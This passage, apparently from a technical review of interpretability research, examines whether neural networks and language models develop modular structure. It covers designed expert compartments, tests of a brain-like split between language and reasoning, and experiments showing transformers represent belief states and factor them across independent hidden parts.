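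The ablation results were weaker. Disabling a group in the second of the three fully connected layers lowered accuracy by 22.4 points on the classes that mainly used it and 11.4 points on the others, a gap of 11.0, compared with 10.6 in the ordinary network. In the third layer, the gap was 18.2 points in the network with built-in compartments and 6.8 in the ordinary one, which is much stronger evidence of functional modularity. The second-layer result suggests that a group's usual inputs can be a poor guide to what depends on it.

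The competition also had to take place during training. Rossigneux and Haroun trained another version with the same objective but left every group on. Its groups still preferred particular classes, but accuracy dropped sharply when only the preferred group was left on, because each group had learned to rely on the others.

### What control over the dividing lines costs

Designers can fix the location of a network's compartments in advance, but functions follow the intended lines only if the training conditions push them to. The pressure could make a network worse at its task, since it rules out solutions that would otherwise be available. Wang and colleagues describe EMO as matching the standard model when all the experts are present, but it scored slightly lower on four of their five sets of tests:

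| Test | Standard model | EMO |
|---|---|---|
| Nine multiple-choice tests | 63.9 | 63.1 |
| Five tests with written answers | 59.7 | 57.9 |
| MMLU | 42.4 | 42.8 |
| MMLU-Pro, a harder version | 19.3 | 18.5 |
| GSM8K, school mathematics problems | 13.9 | 12.0 |

On miscellaneous questions that belonged to no single subject, the small subsets of experts did worse than small models trained from scratch. Wang and colleagues consider this a natural consequence of modularity, since no small set of experts covers everything.

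Imposing the document rule only late in training makes a model less modular than imposing it from the start. When Wang and colleagues trained a standard model and then applied the rule for a final 50 billion tokens, keeping only 25% of the experts lowered its MMLU score by 3.5 points, compared with 1.4 for EMO. The standard model without this extra training lost far more, so developers could add some modularity to a model they have already trained.

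Rossigneux and Haroun's network was 57.8% accurate with four competing groups, compared with 58.8% without competition. Accuracy was 56.8% with 16 groups and 51% in a version with a learned router. AlKhamissi and colleagues' models matched or beat comparable models without planned specialisation, although the gains were less consistent at 3 billion parameters than at 1 billion. Their main drawback is memory use, because each model stores four copies of every layer.

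These losses are small enough that a developer who wanted predictable parts might accept them. But EMO has only 14 billion parameters and uses one billion per token, and AlKhamissi and colleagues have not gone beyond 3 billion parameters. Nobody knows how large the losses from the same control would be in a model the size of Command A+.

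## Language models and the brain's division between language and reasoning

AlKhamissi and colleagues built the brain's divisions into their models by choosing the experts and labelling the first examples. Researchers in neuroscience and linguistics have made the stronger claim that any language model that reasons well will need a similar division, whether designers build it in or training produces it. They predicted this before the main tests, and several groups have since looked for the division in ordinary models.

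### The networks in the human brain

*Dissociating Language and Thought in Large Language Models* (Mahowald, Blank and colleagues, 2024) reviews the evidence that people process language and reason with different parts of the brain. The language network, a set of connected areas in the frontal and temporal lobes, responds when people listen to, read or produce sentences, but not when they do arithmetic, follow computer code, listen to music or think about what somebody else believes. People with global aphasia caused by brain damage lose almost all ability to produce or understand language, yet some can still play chess, solve arithmetic problems and reason about cause and effect.

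Formal reasoning, such as mathematics, logic and understanding code, draws on the multiple demand network, which becomes more active as a task gets harder. The more damage patients have in this network, the worse they tend to do on tests of fluid intelligence. The theory of mind network is active when people work out what others believe, want or intend, even if the situation involves no words. Some neuroscientists also describe a network for intuitive physics, which people use to judge how objects will behave.

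Some of these boundaries are in dispute. Some critics say that the case for a separate language network relies too heavily on brain scans, and others doubt that the form of language can be separated from its use. Physical reasoning makes prediction especially difficult because Mahowald and colleagues list it among the functions of the multiple demand network, while Han and colleagues assign it to a separate network. A language model that used the same neurons for physics and mathematics would fit Mahowald and colleagues' description and contradict Han and colleagues'.

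### What the brain was supposed to predict

Mahowald and colleagues distinguish two kinds of competence. Formal competence means getting the form of language right, such as saying "the dogs in my bedroom are asleep" rather than "is asleep". Functional competence means using language to do things in the world, which requires reasoning, factual knowledge, keeping track of a story and understanding other people.

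"Dissociating Language and Thought in Large Language Models" argued that the models of the time had nearly mastered formal competence in English (knowledge of the language's rules and patterns) but were unreliable at functional competence (using language to do things in the world). GPT-3, for example, could add two-digit numbers but did poorly with three-digit ones. Because people use separate brain networks for the two, the paper suggested that models that succeed at real-life language use "will need to be modular". Designers could build in this division, for instance by connecting a language model to a calculator, or it could emerge during training.

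This is an advance prediction that a division exists and that it separates language from everything else. It does not specify where in the system the division would be or how complete it should be. Its main weakness is that it generalizes from the brain to all successful systems, since humans are a single example. Mahowald and colleagues accepted that a system without the division could in principle behave in the same way. Elsewhere they called it a speculation that models would "require or benefit from" separate mechanisms. A capable model with no division would refute the claim that models need one, but not the claim that they benefit from one.

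### Finding units by their activity

Neuroscientists locate the language network in each person with a short test called a localizer, which compares brain activity in response to sentences and to lists of invented words. AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025), in *The LLM Language Network*, gave the same test to language models, using 240 sentences and 240 strings of invented words. They treated each number in the residual stream after each layer as a unit, so a model with 32 layers and a stream of 4,096 numbers had 131,072 units. They then picked the units whose activity was most consistently higher for sentences than for invented words.

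Setting the top 1% of these units to zero destroyed the language abilities of all ten models tested. One model then continued "The quick brown fox" with "foxfool foolfoolfoolfool". It still wrote "jumps over the lazy dog" when the same number of randomly chosen units were set to zero. Setting just the top 0.125% to zero, or about 164 units in the example above, clearly impaired performance on three sets of language tests.

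The results for reasoning and social inference were much less consistent. The researchers used the corresponding localizers for the multiple demand and theory of mind networks, and found units whose removal selectively impaired reasoning in only three of the ten models and social inference in only four.

In *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025) doubt even the language result. Units are rarely at exactly zero in normal use, so setting them to zero may break a model for reasons unrelated to their function. A few units also have activations up to 20 times as large as others in the same layer, and merely rounding these activations can ruin a model. Hanna and colleagues suspect that the localizer selected such units because their activations are large.

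That suspicion is only partly convincing. AlKhamissi and colleagues ranked units by a t-value, which divides the difference between two averages by its standard error. Multiplying all of a unit's activations by 20 leaves its t-value unchanged, so size alone would not put a unit on the list. But an unusually large unit that also responded reliably to sentences could still make the list, and setting it to zero would do disproportionate damage.

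A follow-up study by Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025), *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*, weakened the case for specialized reasoning units. They tested 11 language models and 5 models that also take images, with 3 to 90 billion parameters. To find social units, they compared unit activity on stories about a person with an outdated belief and stories about an outdated photograph. To find mathematical units, they compared activity on hard and easy sums. Disabling the most active 1% of units did not reduce performance significantly more than disabling random ones. On one mathematics test, disabling the least active units reduced performance the most. Disabling the mathematical units also harmed social reasoning more than disabling the social units did.

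These results are at least as much evidence against the localizers as against the prediction. The social localizer had only ten stories of each type, and the mathematical one used only addition and subtraction. The approach has worked better within grammar. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues) applied it to 67 features of English syntax in seven models. It found that the models used the same units for different kinds of agreement, and that these units contributed to their performance.

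### Comparing whole circuits

Hanna and colleagues avoided the localizers by finding a circuit for each of ten tasks in five models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. Five tasks were formal, such as making a verb agree with its subject or forming the plural of an invented word. The other five were functional, such as naming a country's capital or tracking which object is in which box.

Their circuits consisted of connections between attention heads, MLP blocks, the input and the output. To test one, the researchers gave the model a normal input, such as "The keys on the cabinet", but supplied every connection outside the circuit with the signal it would carry for "The key on the cabinet". If the circuit contains everything that matters, the model should still prefer "are" to "is". They measured this with a score called faithfulness:

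F = (circuit's score − score on the altered input) / (whole model's score − score on the altered input).

Suppose the score is the probability of a plural verb minus the probability of a singular one. If the whole model scores 0.8 on the normal input and −0.7 on the altered one, a circuit that scores 0.6 has a faithfulness of 1.3/1.5, or about 0.87. Hanna and colleagues looked for the smallest circuit with a faithfulness of at least 0.85 for each task. On average, these circuits contained between 0.7% and 3% of a model's connections.

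They then compared circuits by overlap and cross-task faithfulness. Overlap is the number of connections two circuits share, divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. Cross-task faithfulness is the score that one task's circuit achieves on another task.

| Pair of tasks | Median overlap | Median cross-task faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Two formal tasks | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| Two functional tasks | 0.11 | 0.14 |
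| One of each | 0.11 | 0.01 or 0.05, depending on the direction |

In these models, the circuits for formal tasks overlapped only slightly more with each other than with the circuits for functional tasks. If the models had a single language network, the overlap among formal tasks should have been high, and it was not. The overlaps were still well above chance, since two random circuits, each with 2% of the connections, would have an overlap of about 0.01.

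The circuits for formal and functional tasks may overlap partly because the functional tasks were also written in English. To check, the researchers added arithmetic written in symbols and a task of repeating random tokens. The circuits for these still had an average overlap of 0.09 with those for the formal tasks. Most of the connections common to all the circuits ran between MLP blocks, at every depth of the model. Excluding these common connections lowered the median overlap only from 0.11 to 0.10.

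Cross-task faithfulness gives a different result because it accounts for how much each connection matters. Two circuits of 100 connections that share only ten have an overlap of about 0.05, but if those ten account for most of each circuit's performance, each circuit could perform much of the other's task. On this measure, all five formal tasks fell into one cluster, separate from the functional ones. The pattern was clearer when Hanna and colleagues repeated the analysis with whole components or individual neurons instead of connections. Still, a typical formal circuit scored only 0.11 on another formal task, meaning it recovered about a tenth of the model's performance. The models processed formal and functional tasks differently, as predicted, but had nothing like the unified language network that neuroscientists describe.

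### Forty-six tasks in six larger models

Han and colleagues tested a finer version of the prediction, with three kinds of reasoning as well as language. They ran six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters on 46 tasks, which ranged from grammatical agreement and long multiplication to judging whether a rubber duck floats and how someone feels after losing a competition. Each problem had an altered version with a different correct answer, such as "86 + 16 =" for "86 + 15 =".

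They chose neurons by their estimated effect on the answer, using a method called attribution patching. The obvious way to measure this effect is to swap one neuron's activation for its value on the altered problem, see how much the answer changes, and repeat this for every neuron. With more than a million neurons per model, that would take far too long. Attribution patching estimates all the effects together from the model's activations on both versions and the gradient:

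attribution of neuron i = (activation on the original − activation on the altered version) × gradient,

where the gradient is the change in the model's preference for the correct answer per unit of change in the neuron's activation.

Suppose a neuron has an activation of 3 for "The keys on the table" and 1 for "The key on the table", and each extra unit of activation raises the model's preference for "are" by 0.2 (the gradient). Its attribution is (3 − 1) × 0.2 = 0.4. A neuron that detects the plural but doesn't affect the verb has a gradient of zero, so its attribution is also zero. The estimate is exact only if the effect grows in proportion to the change in activation, so the researchers checked it with ablation.

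For each task, they added up the attributions over all the problems. The top 0.1% came to between 1,311 and 2,523 neurons, depending on the model. They measured overlap between tasks the same way Hanna and colleagues did. They also ablated the neurons for one task while the model worked on another.

| Domain | Tasks | Overlap within the domain | Overlap with other domains | Accuracy lost on the domain's other tasks | Accuracy lost in other domains |
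|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal reasoning | 20 | 14.2% | 3.1% | 32.0% | 3.0% |
| Language | 8 | 9.9% | 1.0% | 20.4% | 0.5% |
| Physical reasoning | 9 | 12.7% | 4.7% | 16.0% | 4.1% |
| Social reasoning | 9 | 8.6% | 3.0% | 7.9% | 2.0% |
| All pairs of tasks | 46 | 12.9% | 3.0% | 25.9% | 2.5% |

Every domain showed the predicted pattern. So did every model, with losses 6 to 12 times as large within domains as across them. The evidence is strongest for language and formal reasoning. For social reasoning, the difference in accuracy was not statistically significant. The overall loss within domains, 25.9%, is high partly because formal reasoning supplies 190 of the 290 pairs of tasks. Giving the four domains equal weight lowers it to about 19%, which is still far above the loss across domains.

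Han and colleagues also used an algorithm to sort the tasks into four groups by their overlaps, without giving it the domain labels. Its groups matched the predefined ones with an adjusted Rand index of 0.78, where 1 means identical groupings and 0 means no more agreement than chance. This is good evidence about where the main boundaries lie, but weaker evidence that there are four modules, because the researchers set the number of groups.

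#### How much the models depend on these neurons

Giving a neuron the activation from the altered problem removes its normal contribution and also pushes the model towards the wrong answer. In one model, Han and colleagues tried setting the neurons to zero instead. The losses within each domain fell to 8.5% for language, 6.2% for formal reasoning, 3.7% for physical reasoning and 1.5% for social reasoning. These were still larger than the losses in other domains, so the division between domains remained. But a model that loses its most important neurons for one social task keeps nearly all its ability at other social tasks, which is far less damage than a stroke can do to a person's language.

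Removing more neurons has larger effects. When the researchers set the top 5% to zero and asked about a rubber band left in a hot car, the model without its language neurons got the physics right but made grammatical mistakes. The model without its physical reasoning neurons wrote grammatical sentences but reached wrong conclusions. These results form a double dissociation, but they come from a single example.

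#### Whether the tasks created the pattern

Tasks in the same domain resemble each other in wording as well as in the reasoning they require. Seven of the nine physical tasks used the same layout, with two solved examples before the problem. The overlap might therefore reflect shared vocabulary or format.

To check whether similar wording explained the shared neurons, Han and colleagues grouped the tasks by the similarity of their text instead of their neurons. The best of four measures, which compares the meanings of whole sentences, reached an adjusted Rand index of only 0.39. Belonging to the same domain still predicted shared neurons after they controlled for text similarity, though the link was much weaker with the sentence measure (a coefficient of 0.14) than with the other three (0.38 to 0.47). Similar wording therefore probably explains only some of the overlap.

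The other control was GPT-2, a much older model with 124 million parameters. It did well on the language tasks but got both versions of a reasoning problem right less than 10% of the time. Its neurons separated language from everything else but did not clearly separate the three kinds of reasoning. The tasks and the method therefore do not produce the finer division in every model.

It is weaker evidence that reasoning well requires the division. GPT-2 usually preferred the same answer for both versions of a reasoning problem, so there was little reasoning for attribution patching to detect, regardless of how its neurons were arranged. GPT-2 is also hundreds of times smaller than the other models.

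### Why the two studies differ

Hanna and colleagues found barely more overlap among language tasks than between language and other tasks, while Han and colleagues found about ten times as much. The first study mainly compared connections and the second compared neurons. This difference cannot fully explain the conflicting results, because Hanna and colleagues also found low overlap when they used neurons.

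The number of neurons matters more. Han and colleagues repeated their analysis with larger and smaller selections:

| Neurons kept for each task | Overlap within domains | Overlap across domains | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 12.8% | 2.4% | 5.4 |
| 0.1% | 12.9% | 3.0% | 4.3 |
| 1% | 9.8% | 4.7% | 2.1 |
| 5% | 14.1% | 10.2% | 1.4 |

Larger selections overlap more by chance, but two random sets of 5% would overlap by only about 2.6%, so most of the 10.2% reflects neurons that matter in several domains. The ratio of 1.4 in the last row matches the one Hanna and colleagues found for formal tasks (0.15 against 0.11). Their circuits had to reproduce 85% of a model's performance, so they included many parts of moderate importance. Their neuron-level circuits were closer in size to their circuits of whole components, which included about a quarter of the model. The two studies are therefore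 largely compatible. The few neurons that matter most for a task are specialised, and many of the others serve several domains.

Their choice of tasks probably also contributed. Three of the eight language tasks in the larger study test agreement between words such as "this" or "those" and the noun that follows, so high overlap among them is unsurprising. The five formal tasks in the smaller study had less in common. When Hanna and colleagues compared two nearly identical tasks, naming a country's capital and naming the country from its capital, the overlap rose to 0.43.

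The models differed too. Those in the smaller study had at most 8 billion parameters and no training to follow instructions. Finally, Han and colleagues kept only neurons that supported the correct answer and measured them just before the model gave it, while Hanna and colleagues also kept connections that worked against that answer. Finding out how much each difference matters would require running both methods on the same models and tasks.

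Jamaa and colleagues chose units by their activity rather than their effect on the answer. This may be a simpler explanation for the conflict with the localizer studies, and it could also explain Armstrong and colleagues' results. A unit can respond strongly to a story about a mistaken belief because the story mentions people, without helping the model work out what anyone believes. An inspector looking for reasoning modules should therefore probably start by measuring how units affect the model's answers.

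### Other ways to divide a language model

Researchers who started from the whole model, rather than from the brain's list of functions, have found other divisions. Bhandari, Chen and Gao (2025), in *Unraveling the cognitive patterns of Large Language Models through module communities*, looked for groups of components that serve similar skills in three models with about 7 billion parameters. They had ChatGPT list the skills needed for questions from 174 multiple-choice datasets, then pruned each model for each dataset to see which blocks of weights the model needed for it. They combined the skill lists with the pruning results to profile the blocks each skill depended on.

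The skills fell into communities that did not match standard categories such as memory, language and social cognition. The blocks also formed communities, each with its own mixture of skills. If a community of blocks were responsible for certain skills, training only those blocks should improve the skills efficiently. Training the matching community changed the weights more than training a random set of blocks of the same size, but gave no clear advantage in accuracy. Training the whole model worked best. Bhandari and colleagues compare this to the brains of birds and small mammals, in which specialised areas depend heavily on one another.

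This result seems to be only weak evidence against a human-like division, because the method could easily miss one. A block can contain millions of weights, and the specialised neurons in the larger models lie side by side in the same layers, so nearly every block would contain neurons for several domains. The profiles are also indirect. If questions that need planning usually also need working memory, the two skills will have similar profiles even if the model uses entirely different neurons for them.

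In an earlier study, *Emergent Modularity in Pre-trained Transformers*, Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2023) did find groups of neurons with distinct functions. They divided the neurons of ordinary transformers into groups resembling the experts in a mixture-of-experts model. Neurons specialised in the same function tended to fall into the same groups, and disturbing a group's activity affected its function. The groups settled early in training, before the individual neurons did. If this also holds for large models, inspectors could check for a predicted division long before training ends.

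A model's functions can also divide by depth. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Spontaneous Functional Differentiation in Large Language Models*, measured whether pairs of attention heads carried the same information or information available only from the two together. Shared information dominated in the early and late layers, while information available only from the pair dominated in the middle layers. They too describe the result as brain-like, although it is unrelated to the boundary between language and reasoning. A model could have both divisions, but if either counts as a resemblance to the brain, a prediction of "brain-like organisation" is too vague to test.

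### From six models to a general principle

Han and colleagues suggest that intelligent systems in general may tend to be modular. They compare brains and language models to bats and birds, which evolved wings separately because both had to fly. With energy use ruled out as the reason for the division between language and reasoning, they propose that it prevents interference between tasks. Predicting the end of a detective novel, for example, may require grammar, logic, physics and an understanding of people's motives at the same time.

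The comparison with wings holds only if the two systems arrived at the same structure independently. Language models learn from human-written text, and people write about equations and jealousy in different words and in different kinds of documents, so the models might have picked up a division already present in the text. The controls for similar wording make this less likely, but they measured the wording of the test problems, not that of the training data. A model trained on computer-generated problems would be a better test, because no human brain would have shaped the data.

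It is also uncertain how closely the models' division matches the brain's. Han and colleagues point out that they hypothesized which brain networks many of their tasks engage, because nobody has tested those tasks on people in a scanner. If scans showed, for instance, that deciding whether a tower of objects is stable mainly engages the multiple demand network, the models' separate neurons for physical reasoning would be evidence of a difference from the brain. They suggest using the models to predict which brain networks a new task will engage, which would test the match directly.

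The overlap within domains is also small. An overlap of 12.9% means that two tasks from the same domain share about 23% of their most important neurons, compared with about 6% for tasks from different domains. The most important neurons for one language task are therefore mostly different from those for another. The human language network, by contrast, responds similarly to grammar and to word meanings.

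This comparison is somewhat biased against the models, because the smallest region a brain scan can distinguish contains many neurons. Two tasks could use different neurons in the same region and look identical in a scan. Tasks in a language model could also share directions of activity without sharing their top neurons, since Saha and colleagues found that grammar and meaning separate much better along directions than by neuron.

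There is little evidence on the original prediction, which was about success. If the division helps models to reason, better models should be more clearly divided. Among the six large models, OLMo-2-32B met the accuracy requirement on the fewest tasks, 35 of 46, yet had the clearest division by both overlap and ablation. Qwen2.5-72B met it on all 46 and was less clearly divided by both measures. A comparison of six models with different sets of tasks cannot settle the question, but it shows no sign that more capable models are more clearly divided.

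All six models date from 2024 or early 2025 and are well behind the frontier of late 2026. They also had to answer each problem without first writing out their reasoning. A model that works through a problem in text can use its language abilities at every step, so the boundary between language and reasoning may be harder to find. The prediction can still be tested on such a model. Disabling its language neurons should damage the grammar of its written reasoning more than the logic.

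## Transformers trained on data with known hidden parts

Researchers at Simplex, which studies the internal representations of AI systems, have used training data to derive how many parts a model should have and how much room each should need. The earlier prediction that language models would separate language from reasoning was based on the human brain and specified neither. The researchers generated artificial text from a process whose hidden parts they had chosen, and calculated how a network's activity should be arranged if it tracked each part separately. They then trained networks on the text and measured how their activity was arranged.

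### Beliefs about a hidden state

A hidden Markov model is a process that moves between hidden states and emits a visible token at each step. The probabilities of each move and each token depend only on the current state. *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) gives a small example that emits a 0, then a 1, then a 0 or 1 at random, and repeats. It has three hidden states, one for each step in the cycle.

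Someone who starts reading at an unknown point cannot be sure of the state, but can give each state a probability. This list of probabilities is called a belief state, although the term implies nothing about whether a network believes things as people do. After each token, the reader calculates

new probability of state j ∝ sum over i of (old probability of state i) × (chance that state i emits this token and moves to j),

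and rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

| Digits seen so far | Fixed 0 comes next | Fixed 1 comes next | Random digit comes next | Chance that the next digit is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| 1, 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |

After either "1, 0" or "0, 1", the next digit is equally likely to be 0 or 1. But the digit after that has a 3/4 chance of being 1 in the first case and is always 0 in the second. A predictor that kept only the odds for the next digit would miss this difference, so the best possible predictor has to keep the belief state. Shai and colleagues therefore predicted that transformers would represent belief states, even though training rewards them only for predicting the next token.

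Their main test used a process with three hidden states and three tokens. Each belief state consists of three probabilities that add up to 1, so it can be drawn as a point in a triangle. For this process, the points form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales. The researchers trained a transformer on the tokens and fitted a linear map from its 64 activations to the three probabilities. The map recovered the same fractal in a two-dimensional subspace of the activations. When they shuffled the belief states among the inputs, all the points collapsed to the centre of the triangle, which shows that the map could not have produced the fractal from unrelated activity.

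A second process emitted two random digits and then their XOR. It has 36 belief states, many of which give the same odds for the next token. The distances between the network's representations matched the distances between belief states much better (R² = 0.95) than the distances between next-token predictions (R² = 0.31). The theory predicted this pattern but only partly predicted where it would appear. This time it was missing from the final layer and appeared only when the researchers combined the activity of all the layers. The final layer can discard any distinction that does not affect the next token.

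Simplex later made more specific predictions about location. Belief updating proceeds one token at a time, whereas attention handles earlier tokens in parallel and can only add up a contribution from each. In a progress report, Simplex (2025) describes calculating the approximate belief such a sum could produce. Activity after the first attention step resembled this approximation, though not perfectly.

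### One joint belief or several separate ones

Suppose a process contains two hidden switches. An observer thinks the first is on with probability 0.7 and the second with probability 0.2, and has no reason to think they are related. A *joint* representation stores the probability of every combination: 0.14 for both on, 0.56 for only the first, 0.06 for only the second and 0.24 for neither. It needs only three of these numbers, because all four add up to 1. A *factored* representation stores just 0.7 and 0.2, and the probability of each combination can be calculated from them by multiplying the probabilities for the two switches.

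Factoring loses information if the reader's beliefs about the switches are correlated. If two switches are always in the same position, and that position is equally likely to be on or off, the factored representation stores a probability of 0.5 for each switch. It would store the same numbers for two unrelated switches that are each equally likely to be on or off.

For N parts with d₁, d₂, …, d_N dimensions, the two representations need

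joint: (d₁ × d₂ × … × d_N) − 1 dimensions,
factored: (d₁ − 1) + (d₂ − 1) + … + (d_N − 1) dimensions.

The joint figure grows exponentially with the number of parts, while the factored figure grows in proportion to it.

In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) prove that representing beliefs about each part separately loses no information if the parts are conditionally independent. Conditional independence here means that, for each token, the table of probabilities for the whole process is a product of separate tables, one for each part. If the beliefs about the parts start out uncorrelated, each token then updates each belief separately, so they stay uncorrelated.

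The parts may still influence each other, provided they don't remain entangled after the reader has seen the token. For example, the second switch could behave differently whenever the first emits a 1, as long as the token reveals what the first emitted.

The theorem shows that a network could factor without loss, but a network with enough room could also use the joint representation. The researchers hypothesised that transformers would tend to factor even then, and even when factoring made their predictions worse.

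### Five hidden parts and 433 tokens

To test this, the researchers combined five processes. Three were the fractal process from 2024, and two were processes that a single quantum bit of memory can generate but no finite hidden Markov model can. Each has three dimensions, so a joint representation needs 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions, while a factored one needs 5 × 2 = 10, arranged in five two-dimensional subspaces at right angles to each other.

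At each step, the three fractal processes each emit one of three sub-tokens, and the other two processes each emit one of four. Each of the 3³ × 4² = 432 combinations has its own token, and one more token marks the start of the sequence. For instance, the sub-tokens 2, 0, 1, 3 and 1 become token 200. The network receives only this arbitrary label, so it has to infer from the statistics of the sequences that tokens 200 and 201 have something in common.

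The main network was a small transformer in the style of GPT-2, with four layers and a residual stream of 120 numbers. It trained on sequences of eight tokens, without weight decay. A linear map from its activity recovered the beliefs about all five parts, which would be possible under either hypothesis. But the factored hypothesis predicted that 10 dimensions would account for 95% of the variance in the network's activity, while the joint hypothesis predicted 135 (fewer than 242 because some dimensions vary very little). The network needed about 100 dimensions before training and 11 after.

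The main network's stream had only 120 numbers, so it could not have held 135 dimensions, and its result is not evidence that training favors fewer dimensions. That evidence comes from larger networks, with streams of up to 480 numbers, which gave similar results. Networks trained on sequences of 33 and 101 tokens also gave similar results. The researchers then linked the five processes in a chain, so that each one's output affected later ones. This made the parts dependent, though still conditionally independent, and the activity settled at 10 dimensions.

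#### Whether the subspaces are at right angles

The researchers varied one part's sub-tokens while keeping the other four sequences fixed to find the subspace for that part. The dimensions of the five subspaces summed to 14, and together the subspaces spanned 12 dimensions, so they shared few directions. The sum exceeded the predicted 10 mainly because the two quantum processes each spread over about four dimensions instead of two.

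The researchers also measured how much the subspaces overlap, because dimensions can add up perfectly even when subspaces are not at right angles. For example, two lines that cross at 30° have one dimension each and together span a plane. The researchers defined overlap as the average squared cosine of the angles between two subspaces, which is 0 at right angles and 0.75 for the two lines. During training, the overlap fell sharply for all ten pairs of parts, but only in the first two dimensions of each subspace, which are the ones that should matter according to the theory.

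The division was already present in the token embedding, the table that converts each token into a list of numbers before the first layer. After training, this table had about 12 important dimensions. Telling three sub-tokens apart takes two dimensions and telling four apart takes three, so the five parts together need (3 × 2) + (2 × 3) = 12. The table had no such structure before training.

#### Why a network might factor

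The way transformers produce their output may encourage factoring. They exponentiate scores to get probabilities, so adding scores multiplies probabilities. When the five parts are independent, the probability of a token is the product of five probabilities, so each subspace can add its own contribution to the token's score.

The subspaces in this experiment don't show whether the network represents beliefs or only its next prediction. In these five processes, each belief corresponds to exactly one set of odds for the next sub-token, so a network that represented only its next prediction, one part at a time, would produce the same subspaces. The XOR process from 2024 made it possible to distinguish beliefs from next-token predictions, but it was not built from several parts.

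### When factoring makes predictions worse

The researchers then broke conditional independence by replacing some tokens at random. For example, suppose each of the two switches is equally likely to be on or off, and a display shows both positions correctly half the time and a random combination the other half. When the display shows both switches on, each is on with probability 0.75, and both are on with probability 0.625. If the beliefs were uncorrelated, the probability that both are on would be 0.75² ≈ 0.56. The beliefs are correlated because the display is either right about both switches or uninformative about both, and a factored representation cannot store this correlation.

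The researchers trained networks on noisy data, with between 0% and 50% of the tokens replaced. At every noise level, the networks' activity first collapsed to about 10 dimensions within hundreds of training steps. With up to 5% noise, it stayed close to the factored arrangement. With 10% or more, it gradually expanded into more dimensions as the networks recovered the information that factoring had lost. Even at 50%, the final arrangement was closer to the factored prediction than to the joint one.

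Shai and colleagues take this as evidence of an inductive bias, meaning a tendency of the network and its training to favour one kind of solution over another. The results support a bias in what networks learn first, but they are weaker evidence that networks tend to keep the factored solution. Beliefs about the separate parts probably account for most of what can be predicted, so gradient descent might learn them first and the smaller corrections later, however the network arranges them. To predict the structure of a network trained on noisy data, someone would need to know how long it had trained as well as what it had trained on.

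The result held only partly in recurrent networks. In a simple recurrent network with 32 neurons per layer, 10 dimensions accounted for about 95% of the variance, as in the transformers. With 64 neurons, it took about 16 dimensions. LSTMs, a more elaborate type of recurrent network, spread their activity over more dimensions even at 32 neurons. A recurrent network with 256 neurons was large enough for the joint representation, but the representation it learned was still closer to the factored one. Training on this data seems to favour factoring in several architectures, but the count of 10 dimensions holds best for transformers.

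### Working out the parts of a process

The researchers in these experiments knew the parts because they had built the process. *From monoliths to modules* (Boyd, Nowak and colleagues, 2025) addresses the reverse problem of dividing a process into parts that are not known in advance. It treats a model of the world as a transducer, a device with a hidden memory that turns a sequence of inputs, such as actions, into a sequence of outputs, such as observations.

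Their method looks for the smallest group of outputs and memory variables that can be split off as a transducer driven by everything else. A group counts as a separate part if the past gives no further information about its future once its present memory and future inputs are known. The method then removes that part and repeats the search on what remains.

One of their examples is a solar-powered Mars rover. Its camera images depend on the motor commands only through the rover's position, so navigation splits off first. The battery and the internal temperature form a single part, because the heater needs power and the battery's efficiency depends on temperature. The weather forms another part, because nothing the rover does affects it. A designer might well have listed power and heating as separate modules.

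Boyd and colleagues also prove that joining the smallest possible predictors of the parts gives the smallest possible predictor of the whole. This supports the idea that a belief about a complicated world can be divided into beliefs about its parts. In principle, an investigator could run the method on training data to identify the parts, then use them to predict a network's subspaces before inspecting it.

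The method requires the joint probabilities of long histories, which are often impossible to compute in practice. It does not yet handle feedback, and it can give different divisions depending on how ties are broken. The rover is a worked example, and Boyd and colleagues have not applied the method to a trained network.

### Whether large language models factor

Nobody knows the process that generates human text, so we can't calculate how many dimensions a language model should use. Shai and colleagues argue that frontier models will nevertheless be under extreme pressure to factor, because they have so much to represent in a limited number of dimensions. A residual stream with 4,096 dimensions could jointly represent only seven three-state parts, since seven need 3⁷ − 1 = 2,186 dimensions and eight need 6,560. If the model factored the parts, using two dimensions for each, the same stream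 could hold 2,048 of them.

This is a good argument that large models do not use one joint representation for everything, but a weaker one that they use a separate subspace for each part, since a model could represent small groups of related parts jointly or ignore many of them. If text has more than 2,048 hidden parts of this size, their subspaces cannot all be at right angles in such a stream.

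Text also probably violates conditional independence. Suppose someone sends a curt reply, perhaps because they are angry or in a hurry. If the next sentence mentions a train to catch, anger becomes less likely. Beliefs about anger and hurry are correlated because one word can be evidence about several hidden causes without revealing what each contributed. The experiments with noise had a similar violation, and the final arrangement depended on its size, which nobody has measured for text. Shai and colleagues see their results as a reason for optimism about the fractured representations that Kumar and colleagues described, but data that divides cleanly is the easiest case.

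#### Looking for belief states in more realistic settings

*Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (Jerpelea, 2026) moved closer to real text by planting one hidden variable in ordinary documents written by a language model. As the model wrote, Jerpelea pushed its activity along one of eight unrelated directions, and the hidden variable was which direction was active. At each token, the active direction had a 95% chance of staying the same and otherwise switched to one of its two neighbours on a ring. Jerpelea then trained a new transformer with 110 million parameters on the documents.

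A linear map from the new model's activity accounted for 49% of the variation in the ideal belief about the active direction. It identified the direction correctly 57.7% of the time, compared with 76.2% for an ideal observer with access to the original model. For a model trained on text in which the direction could jump anywhere, not just to a neighbour on the ring, the map still accounted for 41% of the variation. Most of the 49% therefore came from recognising how each direction affects the text, and only a little from having learned the ring. The experiment shows that a model can track a hidden variable amid everything else in the text, but it could not test factoring because only one variable was known.

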